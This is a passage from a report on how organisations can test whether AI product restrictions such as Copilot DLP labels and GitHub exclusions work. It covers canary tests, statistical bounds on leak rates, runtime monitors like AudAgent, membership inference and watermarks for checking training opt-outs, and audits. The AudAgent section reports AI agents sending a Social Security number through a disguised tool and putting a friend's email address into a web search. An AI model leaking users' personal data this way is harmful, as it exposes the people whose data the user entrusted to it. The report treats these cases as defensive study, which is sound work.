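The user also saw different results in the two tests. In 2025, Redmond reported that Copilot Chat showed no trace of a blocked document, but in 2026 it mentioned the blocked email. Microsoft now documents that blocked items can appear as citations. A tester who expected no mention of the blocked email could have counted the Project Bunny reply as a leak.

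### The test, step by step

1. List the settings and the surfaces. The organisation writes down each restriction it relies on and each place where staff can use the AI product. Exact product names matter here. Redmond also tested a policy that blocks prompts containing data such as card numbers. In a reply under Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025), he told a reader that he had tried it only in "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" and not in "Microsoft Copilot chat".

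2. Write down the expected result for each pair of setting and surface, with the vendor's page it comes from and the date. "Blocked" is too vague. The tester needs to know whether the assistant should refuse, answer from other files, or name the file without using its contents.

3. Plant canaries. A canary is a unique, harmless marked item, and if its marker turns up in an answer, the assistant has read the item. The haulage company could invent a driver called Osbert Quillfeather, give him a night allowance of £41.37, and put him in a spreadsheet. The name should be in the file's contents and not in its title, because the assistant may cite the title of a blocked file. Each copy needs a different invented driver, so that a leak reveals which copy the assistant read.

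4. Ask for the canaries with the restriction off. Turning off the real payroll rule, even for an hour, would open the real salaries to the assistant, so it is safer to start with unlabelled canaries. A feature switch needs a separate test tenant or a spare account. If the assistant can't find a canary, the tester has to solve that first. The search may not have indexed the file yet, or the test account may lack permission to open it.

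5. Turn the restriction on and repeat the same requests. The tester should first wait out the delay that the vendor documents, which can vary by program. According to GitHub, the Vim editor fetches Copilot's exclusions each time someone opens a file, while Visual Studio picks up a change immediately only if the programmer restarts it. The test also needs more than one account. Microsoft lets customers exempt groups from a Copilot policy and gives the example of a merger team that can still get summaries of merger documents. If the haulage company exempts its payroll clerk, the clerk's account should still find Osbert, and a manager's account with access to the same file should not.

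6. Compare the answers with the audit log and, where possible, with network traffic. Justin Henkel, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, told TechTarget that customers should verify that a disabled feature no longer sends data to the AI model or to another company. This is practical for a coding assistant, whose editor extension sends text from the programmer's own machine. The company can route a test laptop through a proxy that decrypts the traffic, then search it for Osbert's name. It works much less well for Copilot Chat, because a file in SharePoint is already on Microsoft's servers and the customer can't watch what happens there.

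7. Save the dated results, including the exact requests and answers, and repeat the test after each vendor change.

For the payroll label, the haulage company's list of expected results might start with these rows, which follow Microsoft's documentation:

| Where the canary is | Where the tester asks | Expected result with the rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled file in SharePoint | Copilot Chat | Contents stay out of the answer; the title may appear as a citation |
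| The same file, open in Excel | Copilot in Excel | Copilot's skills don't work on the file |
| Labelled file on a laptop, open in Excel | Copilot in Excel | The same, once Microsoft's 2026 extension has reached the tenant |
| Labelled email in Sent Items | Copilot Chat | Contents stay out of the answer |
| Labelled email from 2024 | Copilot Chat | No protection |
| Labelled meeting invite | Copilot Chat | No protection |
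| Payroll file uploaded into a prompt | Copilot Chat | No scan of the file, so assume no protection |

The last row is easy to overlook. Microsoft says that DLP can't scan files that users upload into a prompt and checks only the text they type. For the 2024 row, the tester can't send an email dated two years ago, but can find an old one with harmless contents and label it now.

The unprotected rows are worth testing too. If Copilot doesn't find the canary in the meeting invite, the documentation may be out of date, or the request may be too vague for Copilot to find anything.

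### When to test again

A vendor's change can make a test's expected results out of date, as well as its past results. Before GitHub's release of 2 September 2026, a tester at a company with content exclusions should have expected the Copilot command line to read an excluded file. After the release, reading one was a fault, and a company still using its August list of expected results would have marked it as normal.

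Robert Kirk of InterGen Data told TechTarget about a more expensive change. Employees at a large broker-dealer had spent months reviewing a list of words and phrases that a system should flag in staff emails. The company then added a language-processing platform with a feature that extended the search to related language nobody had reviewed. The system flagged millions of items, far more than the staff could check. The company shut it down but still had to review the emails for violations. A trial of the new feature on one week of email would probably have revealed the problem.

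Retesting only after vendor announcements isn't enough, because faults can appear unannounced. When Datadog retested Copilot Studio's logging, two events that had been logged in October were missing again in November. Running a small, fixed set of canary requests every week or month gives the company some chance of noticing such a fault. It also limits how far back an investigation has to go, because investigators can start from the date of the last clean result.

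### Why the place matters

During Microsoft's preview in March 2025, Copilot refused to summarise a labelled document in Copilot Chat, but it wrote the summary if the user opened the same document and asked Copilot on the page. Microsoft documented this as a limit of the preview.

Microsoft extended the policy to its Office apps that spring but built the check differently there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that the apps themselves check whether a policy applies. A test in Copilot Chat therefore runs different code from a test in Word, so a pass in one is weak evidence that the policy works in the other.

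The January 2026 fault, CW1226324, depended on an even smaller difference, because it affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. If an administrator had sent a labelled canary to a colleague, Copilot would have withheld the copy in the colleague's inbox however many times the colleague asked about it. The administrator, however, could have got a summary of the copy in Sent Items. Redmond sent the Project Bunny email himself, so a copy was presumably in his Sent Items and his test may have covered that folder, but testing Drafts would have needed another canary.

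The haulage company should therefore put separate canaries in the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, the archive and a user-created folder, and perhaps one in a shared mailbox. It should also test a labelled attachment and a reply that quotes a labelled message. Sending one request for each test takes less than an hour and would have had a good chance of catching the January fault. No list of places can be complete, but the company can start with those involved in past faults and documented exceptions.

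### How many requests are enough?

Repeating a test matters most when an AI model decides whether to refuse or which files to open. If fixed code makes the decision, the tester usually learns more by testing in a new place than by repeating the same test.

Suppose the assistant leaks the canary with probability *p* on each request and the requests are independent. The probability of seeing no leak in *n* requests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, one can set this probability to 5%:

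(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the leak rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use this approximation for more than 30 patients.

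| Requests without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Twenty clean answers are weak evidence that a setting works, because an assistant that leaks on one request in eight would still produce them about 7% of the time. Even 300 may not be enough for a busy company. An assistant that leaks on 1% of requests would give 300 clean answers about 5% of the time, and if staff make 1,000 requests a month that could touch payroll data, it would leak about ten times a month.

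Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse, to choose the size of a trial. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing, and a researcher wants to know whether an additional treatment lowers that rate. If seven patients receive it and none loses hearing, the researcher can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. An administrator can likewise start from the leak rate the company could tolerate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 requests with no leaks, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

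The formula applies only when there were no leaks. For a restriction that is supposed to be absolute, a single leak is a failure that the company has to investigate. The company can then make a fix and start a new count, but discarding the bad run as a fluke would make the bound meaningless.

Each request should start a new chat. If all 100 are in the same conversation, the assistant can see its earlier refusals and may simply repeat them, so the results are not independent. Requests still need to be repeated when the model's sampling temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in its output) is set to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of programming tasks. It reports that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and that they still varied at temperature zero.

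The variation may also come from only a few situations. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user. The agent passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. These runs tested whether the agent could finish its work, so the proportions don't carry over to restrictions, but the pattern suggests a way to save effort. The haulage company can send five requests for each row of its list, then focus most of the remaining testing on rows where the answers differ or where an AI model makes the decision.

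The tester also has to recognise a leak. A script that searches the answers for "£41.37" will miss "a little over forty pounds". An unusual name is harder for the assistant to paraphrase than an amount, but somebody should still read a sample of the answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none.

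The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. In January 2026, 300 clean requests about inbox messages would have put the bound at 1.0% for the inbox but given no evidence about Sent Items. The same limit applies to accounts, languages, phrasings and software versions that were not tested. If the haulage company spreads its 300 requests evenly over ten places, the bound for each place is 9.5%. That is much looser, but spreading the requests is probably a better use of the same afternoon, because a folder with a missing check may leak every time.

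### Watching an agent while it works

Canary tests only sample an assistant's behaviour, so they can miss something that happens between tests. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool, AudAgent, that instead monitors an AI agent while it runs and compares its handling of data with a written privacy policy.

First, four AI models separately read the policy and convert it into entries with five parts: the type of data, how the company collects it, its purpose, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps the entries on which at least three models agree. If each model is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an entry on which three of the four agree has about a 94% chance of being right. The researchers concede that independence is an idealised assumption, since the models may share training data.

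The agent's controller, the program that passes messages between the user, the AI model and outside tools, runs on the user's machine. AudAgent captures the controller's web traffic and uses Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, to check the text for personal data. AudAgent then tracks each item found as the agent collects, uses and discloses it. If the policy doesn't permit the next step, AudAgent marks that step in red on a diagram or, in blocking mode, stops it.

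Users can add their own rules to AudAgent in plain language. In one experiment, a user asked a Claude-based agent to find more contact details for a friend called Bob. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the agent to process Bob's data, but the user had forbidden it to send certain personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent included Bob's email address in a web search, and AudAgent flagged it. The haulage company could write a similar rule about payroll data.

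In a second experiment, the researchers asked four agents to search the web for a made-up US Social Security number, and all four refused. The researchers then asked the agents to save the number to the user's notes, using a tool that was described as saving files but actually searched the web. The GPT-4o agent refused, the DeepSeek agent warned about the risk and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. With a built-in rule against collecting or disclosing such numbers, AudAgent could block the attempt in every case.

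This result supports using a check outside the model, but it isn't a reliable way to rank the models. The user had asked to save their own number, and the agents had no indication that the tool was disguised. GPT-4o's refusal protected the user here, but it would have blocked a legitimate request if the tool had been genuine. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

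AudAgent's detector is its weakest part. On 100 prompts from one collection, it found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of the items it flagged were correct. On 100 samples from a harder collection, those figures were 52% and 64%. Zheng and colleagues prove that when AudAgent reports compliance, the agent has complied, but the proof assumes that the tool detects all the sensitive data the policy covers. The detector missed data in both tests, so a report of compliance is much weaker evidence than the theorem suggests.

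Converting the policy also loses detail. OpenAI's policy mentions 29 types of data and six purposes, while AudAgent's version has 17 types and two purposes, "relevant" and "irrelevant" to the task. For retention, the tool measures how long an item keeps reappearing in the agent's traffic. It can't measure how long OpenAI stores a copy. Monitoring slowed tasks only slightly, adding 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task, after a start-up delay of about 3.7 seconds.

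AudAgent suits an agent that a company builds or runs itself. It couldn't monitor Copilot Chat's handling of a SharePoint file, because that happens on Microsoft's servers.

Newer tools of this kind focus more on the sequence of an agent's actions. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks the record of an agent's actions against duties in the GDPR, such as the duty to use personal data only for the purpose it was collected for. A filter that examines one message at a time can't check this, because each message may look harmless by itself. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) presents a tool that keeps a running list of what the agent has read. Before the agent sends data out, the tool allows it, makes it less specific, or blocks it. The haulage company's agent might then tell a client that a driver is unavailable without mentioning his sick leave.

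### Barriers outside the AI product

A setting inside the AI product is usually the easiest restriction to apply, since it takes only a few clicks. It can be precise enough to let the payroll clerk open a spreadsheet while preventing Copilot from using it. But it depends on the vendor's software checking the rule everywhere. An organisation can also use barriers that work even if the AI product fails to apply its settings.

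Removing file permissions is the strongest of these barriers for most companies. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* confirms that Copilot has only its user's access, so a route planner who can't open the payroll folder shouldn't be able to reach it through Copilot on any surface, including any that Microsoft adds next year. But removing permissions also stops people from opening the files themselves. The clerk needs the payroll files every day, so this barrier can't keep the clerk's own Copilot away from them.

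Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint feature, is a partial substitute. It leaves permissions unchanged but removes a whole site from users' searches, so Copilot Chat can't find the files there. The clerk can't find them by searching either, and has to know where they are. If the clerk opens one in Excel, Copilot may still use it, as Redmond points out in Office 365 for IT Pros.

Blocking network access stops a program from reaching the AI service. It works best when the service has its own web address. When the vendor serves the AI from the same address as something staff need, the company has to filter individual pages, as the Los Angeles schools apparently did with Google's summaries. TechTarget describes network and access controls as workarounds that the customer has to find and maintain. They also don't affect any processing the vendor does on its own servers, or a phone on a home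 connection unless the company manages the phone.

The last option is to keep the data in a system the assistant isn't connected to, such as separate payroll software. This is the most expensive barrier, since the company pays for a second system and staff have to work in both. It also fails as soon as someone exports a report to Excel. Microsoft's label rule now extends to files stored outside its cloud, so an export should have some protection, but only if it gets a label.

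| Restriction | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting in the AI product | Little, apart from testing | A scope gap or a software fault |
| Removed file permissions | People lose the file | Those who keep access still rely on the setting |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Users can't search the site either | Open files; email |
| Blocked network access | Lost features and constant upkeep | Other networks; processing on the vendor's servers |
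| Data in a separate system | A second system and slower work | Exports, copies and retyped figures |

The barriers are most useful together. If the haulage company restricts the payroll folder to the clerk and the director, only their assistants depend on the label rule for those files. A fault in that rule would then expose less, and the company would have far fewer accounts to test.

### Exporting the settings

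To know when a setting has changed, a company needs regular copies of all its settings, preferably collected automatically. In late July 2026, Microsoft's control panel had a few dozen Copilot settings, but michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365* found that programs could read or change only five of them: web search, image generation, access to open files, the position of Copilot Chat in the menu, and Copilot in the administrators' own panel.

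Even those five were awkward to collect. The interface had been in preview since April and couldn't list the settings, so a program needed the ID of each one in advance. It also required a signed-in person, so a script that ran unattended overnight got an error. A value of 0 meant off for the menu setting but on for image generation, so a script that reported every 0 as "off" would have listed image generation as off when staff could use it. An empty value meant that nobody had configured the setting.

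For the remaining settings, an administrator has to open each page and write down what it shows, which is tedious. With several dozen settings to check, most companies will probably do this once, before an audit, rather than every week.

GitHub does better with content exclusion. Organisation and enterprise owners can manage exclusions through an API, and organisation owners can also review changes to them. If a programmer with administrator rights removes the `.env` rule for a quick fix, the organisation can find out who did it.

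An export contains only the saved values. It would have shown the Friday change, but not Microsoft's decision to exempt Researcher and Analyst from the "No users" setting, because the saved value stayed the same. The company therefore needs both the export and the canaries.

### What to ask before buying

A customer has the most influence before it signs a contract. Some of the questions below are based on advice that security and technology executives gave TechTarget, and others on the limits of the tests above.

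- Does "off" stop the AI from processing data, or does it only hide the button? What does the vendor still collect or store afterwards?
- On which surfaces does each restriction work, and where does the vendor publish that list?
- Will a restriction survive an upgrade, and will it cover features that the vendor adds later?
- Which companies supply the AI models, and can the vendor add another without the customer's approval?
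- Can a program export every setting, along with a history of changes?
- Does the log record a refusal as well as a successful read?
- May the customer run canary tests, and will the vendor supply a separate tenant for them?
- If a restriction fails, will the vendor tell each affected customer which items the AI read?

A vendor may not be able to say yes to all of these. For example, it can't promise that an exclusion written for a code editor will make sense in a product it hasn't designed yet. It could still usefully commit to keeping new features off by default for customers who have a relevant restriction, or to giving 60 days' notice.

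The answers matter more if they are in the contract. The executives suggested clauses that require notice before a material change to the AI, require approval before certain new features, limit other companies' access, and give the customer a right to audit or verify. Large customers can negotiate these. The haulage company, with a few hundred staff, will usually get the vendor's standard terms, but it can ask the questions by email, keep the replies, and choose a different product if the answers are poor.

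These checks help only if someone does them, and the IT department can't test a product it doesn't know about. In a February 2026 poll of 500 US technology and business executives by the consultancy Ernst & Young, cited by TechTarget, 52% of AI projects at department level ran without formal approval or oversight. A depot manager who buys a scheduling assistant with a company card will probably not ask the vendor about log entries.

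## Can outsiders verify that a training opt-out was honoured?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a vendor trained on a particular text, but they have no test that can show it didn't. Suppose the haulage company's payroll clerk turned off ChatGPT's training switch last year and now wants to know whether OpenAI honoured the setting. The clerk could check a feature switch by asking the assistant for a canary and reading the answer. Training, however, happens on the vendor's own machines, and its effect appears only in a later model, perhaps months after the chat.

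The clerk's chats would also be a tiny share of the training data. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the clerk typed 100,000 tokens in a year, about the length of a novel, those would make up one ten-millionth of a trillion-token dataset.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on a model's tendency to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on than to other similar text.

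A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. A tester can run the same process on an existing sentence and record the probability of each token in it. The usual score, called the loss, averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/*L*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L)

Here *L* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. For a three-token phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the loss is 2.30. If training on the phrase raised the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss would fall to 1.34. The simplest test flags any text whose loss is below a set threshold.

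A low loss may only mean that the text is predictable, though. "Please find attached my timesheet" would have a low loss in almost any model. In stronger tests, the tester therefore trains reference models on different samples of data, some with the text and some without, to see what loss to expect in each case.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well these attacks identify training data. They used AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. For models of various sizes trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For one small model, training twice on half the data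 instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

The largest of these models had about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a leading chatbot, and success didn't rise or fall steadily with size. The figures therefore don't apply directly to such a chatbot. But the clerk would have to use a weaker test, because the clerk couldn't train reference models that matched the target, as the researchers did.

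### The false-accusation objection

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a much better test wouldn't be enough. To convince a judge, the clerk has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags text the vendor didn't use. Measuring that rate properly would mean training the same model repeatedly without the clerk's chat and counting how often the test still flagged the chat. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and couldn't afford even one such training run.

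A common shortcut for estimating the test's false positive rate is to run it on text written after the vendor finished collecting data. If the test flags 1% of that text, the estimate is 1%. But newer text also differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions, so the estimate may not hold for older text.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that membership tests, which try to detect whether a model trained on a given text, can detect the text's age instead. The paper used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, and compared Wikipedia articles from after 2023 with older Wikipedia text that Pythia's developers had held back from training. Pythia had trained on neither set, so a sound test would have had an AUC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. A well-known membership test reached 0.7 because it was picking up the age of the text. On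 Wikipedia text from a single period, some of which Pythia had trained on, the same test did little better than guessing.

A model can also learn about something in a text without training on that text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages. The clerk would have the same problem if the driver's overtime dispute had reached a tribunal that publishes its rulings.

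Rezaei and Liu (2022) warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag samples that closely resemble a training example but were not in the training data. A vendor could discredit an auditor in court by demonstrating these false positives. Business letters seem especially prone to them because many, such as payroll letters, are so similar.

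### A code drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to plant text that the owner chooses at random. The haulage company could write 1,000 sentences that differ only in a random nine-digit code, such as "The gate code for the Dunmore depot is 482 139 075". It picks one at random and leaves a sealed copy of the list and the result with a solicitor, so that nobody can later accuse it of choosing the code after the test. The clerk then puts the chosen sentence into opted-out chats and avoids rating any answers, because doing so can permit training. The company keeps the other 999 sentences private.

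When a new model comes out, the tester measures its loss on each of the 1,000 sentences and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the vendor never used the planted sentence, the model can't depend on which one the company drew, though it may well favour some codes, perhaps those with repeated digits. The planted sentence then has a 5 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top five. In general, with *N* candidates, the probability of rank *k* or better is at most *k*/*N*. The tester doesn't need to train a model or know anything about the vendor's data to calculate this.

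If 1,000 customers ran this test on a vendor that honoured every opt-out, about five of them would get a rank of 5 or better by luck, so a rank of 5 does not mean that the vendor is 99.5% likely to have broken its promise. A suspicious result is a reason to repeat the test with a new draw. Even a convincing result would show only that the code reached the training data, and a colleague might have pasted it into an account with training turned on.

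The tester also needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that vendors typically restrict access to such data. OpenAI and Google return some token probabilities through their APIs, according to *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), but availability varies by model. If an API lists only the most likely next tokens, it may leave out the digits of a random code. The model behind the API may also differ from the one in the app that the clerk used.

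A poor rank, such as 400, doesn't show that the vendor honoured the opt-out. The vendor may have used the chat but filtered out the odd-looking code, or it may be saving the chat for its next model. Canaries that enter training early can also give very different measurements from those that enter late, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), and which group leaves the stronger signal depends on the training settings. A code that appears only a few times may leave too faint a trace to detect.

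### How many copies does a trap need?

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether made-up text hidden in a book could be used to detect that a language model was trained on it, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to recognise copied maps. The researchers inserted one made-up sequence of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into each of a set of public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times. The developers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model then trained it from scratch on 3 trillion tokens that included these books.

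The test could not detect short or medium-length sequences, even when they were repeated 100 times. It reached an AUC of 0.75 on 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times. Sequences with unusual wording were easier to detect.

A 100-token sequence repeated 1,000 times is 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. A publisher can hide that much text in web pages where readers won't see it, but the clerk would have to paste the same nonsense into chats 1,000 times. Larger models tend to memorise more, so a commercial chatbot might memorise the sequence from fewer copies.

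Developers also delete repeated text before training, which can accidentally remove traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to avoid this. It says that quality filters might still affect traps and that a developer who knew about them could deliberately remove them.

### Combining many weak signals

Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which tests a whole collection of text instead of one passage. An author supplies published text and similar text that nobody else has seen, such as drafts. The tester runs several membership tests on half of each set to learn which tests are informative, then applies the best combination to the other halves and checks whether the scores for the published and unseen text differ by more than chance.

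On Pythia, the method distinguished training text from held-back text in every part of the dataset at a significance level of 0.1, and it raised no false alarms when both sets were held-back text. It needed only 1,000 passages, but it also needed the model's loss, which Maini and colleagues expected a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, to obtain from the vendor.

Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs from its drafts, and that publishing it influences other pages the model may learn from. An opted-out customer could largely avoid both problems because it doesn't publish its chats and can choose at random which text to submit. The haulage company could write 2,000 invented delivery notes, enter a random 1,000 into the opted-out account, and keep the rest private. If the two sets then scored very differently, chance would be an unlikely explanation.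 But 1,000 delivery notes are very little text for a large model, so the test might show no difference even if the vendor had trained on them all.

A later method, *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), does not need token probabilities. It may fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the passages, which could easily happen if a vendor trains on only a sample of its chats.

### When the model returns only text

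A tester can estimate a model's hidden word probabilities by asking it to continue the same text many times and recording the first word of each reply. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, did this for each word of a passage, giving partial credit for words of similar meaning. Their test detected an average of 42% of the training texts across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, at a false positive rate of 5%. Detection rates varied widely between models, and the rate for Claude was 22%.

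The test is a real advance in access because it works on commercial models where outsiders can see only the answers. But the 5% comes from a benchmark of known texts, so it is weak evidence of how often the test would flag the clerk's chats if they had not been used in training. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore still applies.

Watermarks avoid that objection. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, pick 250 pairs of common words at random and have an AI model lightly edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. Later they ask the suspect model to write thousands of texts and check whether the words in the chosen pairs appear together more often than the words in other pairs. Because the choice of pairs is random, they can prove a limit on the false positive rate, much as with the random code.

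They tested this on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The median p-value (the probability of a signal at least this strong if the model hadn't used the data) was below 0.01 for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For one of the datasets, they then mixed the watermarked text with other text:

| Model | Watermarked text only | 3.3% watermarked | 1.6% | 0.7% |
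|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.265 | 0.178 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Below 0.0000001 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

At 0.7%, the signal was significant at the 0.05 level in the two larger models but not in the smaller ones. The better result in larger models is encouraging, but one customer's chats would be a far smaller share than 0.7% at a big vendor. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method at the scale of a model's main training run. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) detected a different, paraphrase-based watermark in a model trained on the marked text, but that model had only about 410 million parameters.

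### Chats used for feedback training

Vendors may use chats in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to ratings of its answers. This changes how the model tends to respond but leaves little trace of the chats' exact words. When Chen and colleagues planted random strings in documents and trained models this way, the usual canary test for detecting such strings had an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

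The three Google researchers designed a canary for this case. An auditor opens accounts with the service and uploads documents that contain a rare marker. The auditor then asks questions about the documents and instructs the model to insert a nonsense string, such as "ZXYPRKLMQST", in its answer whenever the marker is present. The auditor gives good ratings to answers that comply. If the vendor trains on the documents and the ratings, the new model should be slightly more likely to produce the string when a document contains the marker, even without the instruction.

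Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. At a false positive rate of 10%, the test detected 67% of the question-answering models that had used the documents, with a wide confidence interval of 33% to 77%. The canaries made up 1% of the training examples. At 0.1%, the signal almost vanished. Feedback datasets can have only tens of thousands of examples, so the researchers think a determined auditor could reach 1% with hundreds or thousands of chats.

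A positive result would still need careful interpretation. If half of all vendors broke their promise, 87% of the accusations would be right. By the same formula, only about 43% would be right if one vendor in ten did. The researchers also set their threshold using models they knew had not been trained on the documents, and outsiders have no such version of ChatGPT.

On a personal ChatGPT account, the auditor's good ratings would permit the training that the test is meant to detect. The method suits promises that protect documents even after a rating, such as those in a business contract.

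### Has anyone tested a chatbot's training switch?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a live commercial chatbot's training switch. The studies above either used models that researchers had trained themselves or looked for public text in commercial models. The dispute in September 2026 over whether ChatGPT's switch had turned itself back on therefore rested on users' memories and OpenAI's assurances.

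A test could use 40 accounts on the same plan, 20 with training allowed and 20 opted out. The tester would draw one code for each account from a separate list of 1,000 and plant it the same number of times in each account's chats. If the vendor used none of the opted-out chats, about one of the 20 opted-out codes would rank in the top 5% of its list by chance, and four or more would do so only about 1.6% of the time.

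The 20 accounts with training allowed would show whether the method can detect anything. If their codes also ranked no better than chance, the test would not show whether the switch works. If their codes ranked high and those from the opted-out accounts did not, that would be fairly good evidence that the switch works, at least for that model and that use of the data. The tester would still need token probabilities and perhaps thousands of copies, which may be why nobody has published such a test.

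### Looking inside the vendor

An inspector with access to the vendor's data pipeline could avoid most of the statistics. The inspector would follow chats from opted-out test accounts through each copy and filter to the files that a training run reads, then search those files for the planted codes. One exact match would prove that an opted-out chat had reached the files, which a ranking test can only suggest. The inspector could also see which step had let the chat through.

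The vendor can run checks that outsiders can't. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers insert canaries during the same training run that produces the final model, so that the results apply to the model people will use. The paper's audits measure how much a model reveals about its training data, but a vendor could send similar canaries through the opted-out route and confirm that none reach the training files.

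Someone inspecting the training data has to trust that the vendor has shown every copy and that the files are the ones used to train the released model. A search for exact text would also miss chats that the vendor had summarised or rewritten. An outside test avoids these problems because it examines the released model itself, however the data got there, so the two methods work best together.

A dispute in September 2026 shows why the vendor's records matter. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, found by one of its internal models. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related results and had put all his drafts into OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster recalls asking whether the model had trained on those sessions. By his account, OpenAI told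 him that the model didn't search through users' data, but nobody answered when he repeated the question about training.

In its first public account, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the mathematicians' private data. But it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). No evidence shows that their private work was in the model's training data.

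Removing names from chats protects the people who wrote them but makes it harder for the vendor to tell whose chats a model was trained on. An inspector could no longer look up a customer's chats by account. A nine-digit code planted in the chats might still be there, unless the software that strips out personal details had removed it as a phone number.

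## What do certificates, audits and laws require vendors to prove?

Auditors already work inside AI vendors, with access to staff, records and systems that customers never see. But the usual audits check whether the vendor runs its business as it described, and seldom include turning on a customer's setting and trying to get past it. American law mostly requires that a vendor's conduct match its statements. European law requires more, and Dutch public bodies have used it to get an independent assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

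### What the auditors test

Business customers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor's managers describe the system and list the controls they use to meet the criteria, and an independent accountant tests those controls. A Type I report concerns a single date, while a Type II report covers a period, often six to twelve months, and gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it.

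A control in this sense is usually a task the vendor's staff perform, such as having a second engineer approve each code change. The auditor might pick 25 of the year's changes and check that each was approved. All 25 could pass even if the software started ignoring customers' DLP policies that year, because a reviewer can approve a change without noticing the bug. The report may also list controls that customers have to run themselves, such as choosing the right settings.

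The vendor decides which systems a SOC 2 report covers, so a new AI feature is covered only when the vendor includes it. OpenAI left its Atlas browser out of its SOC 2 and ISO attestations while companies were trying the beta. It also warned that its security and compliance commitments for ChatGPT Enterprise did not apply to Atlas. A customer with OpenAI's SOC 2 report could easily have assumed that it covered every product that included ChatGPT.

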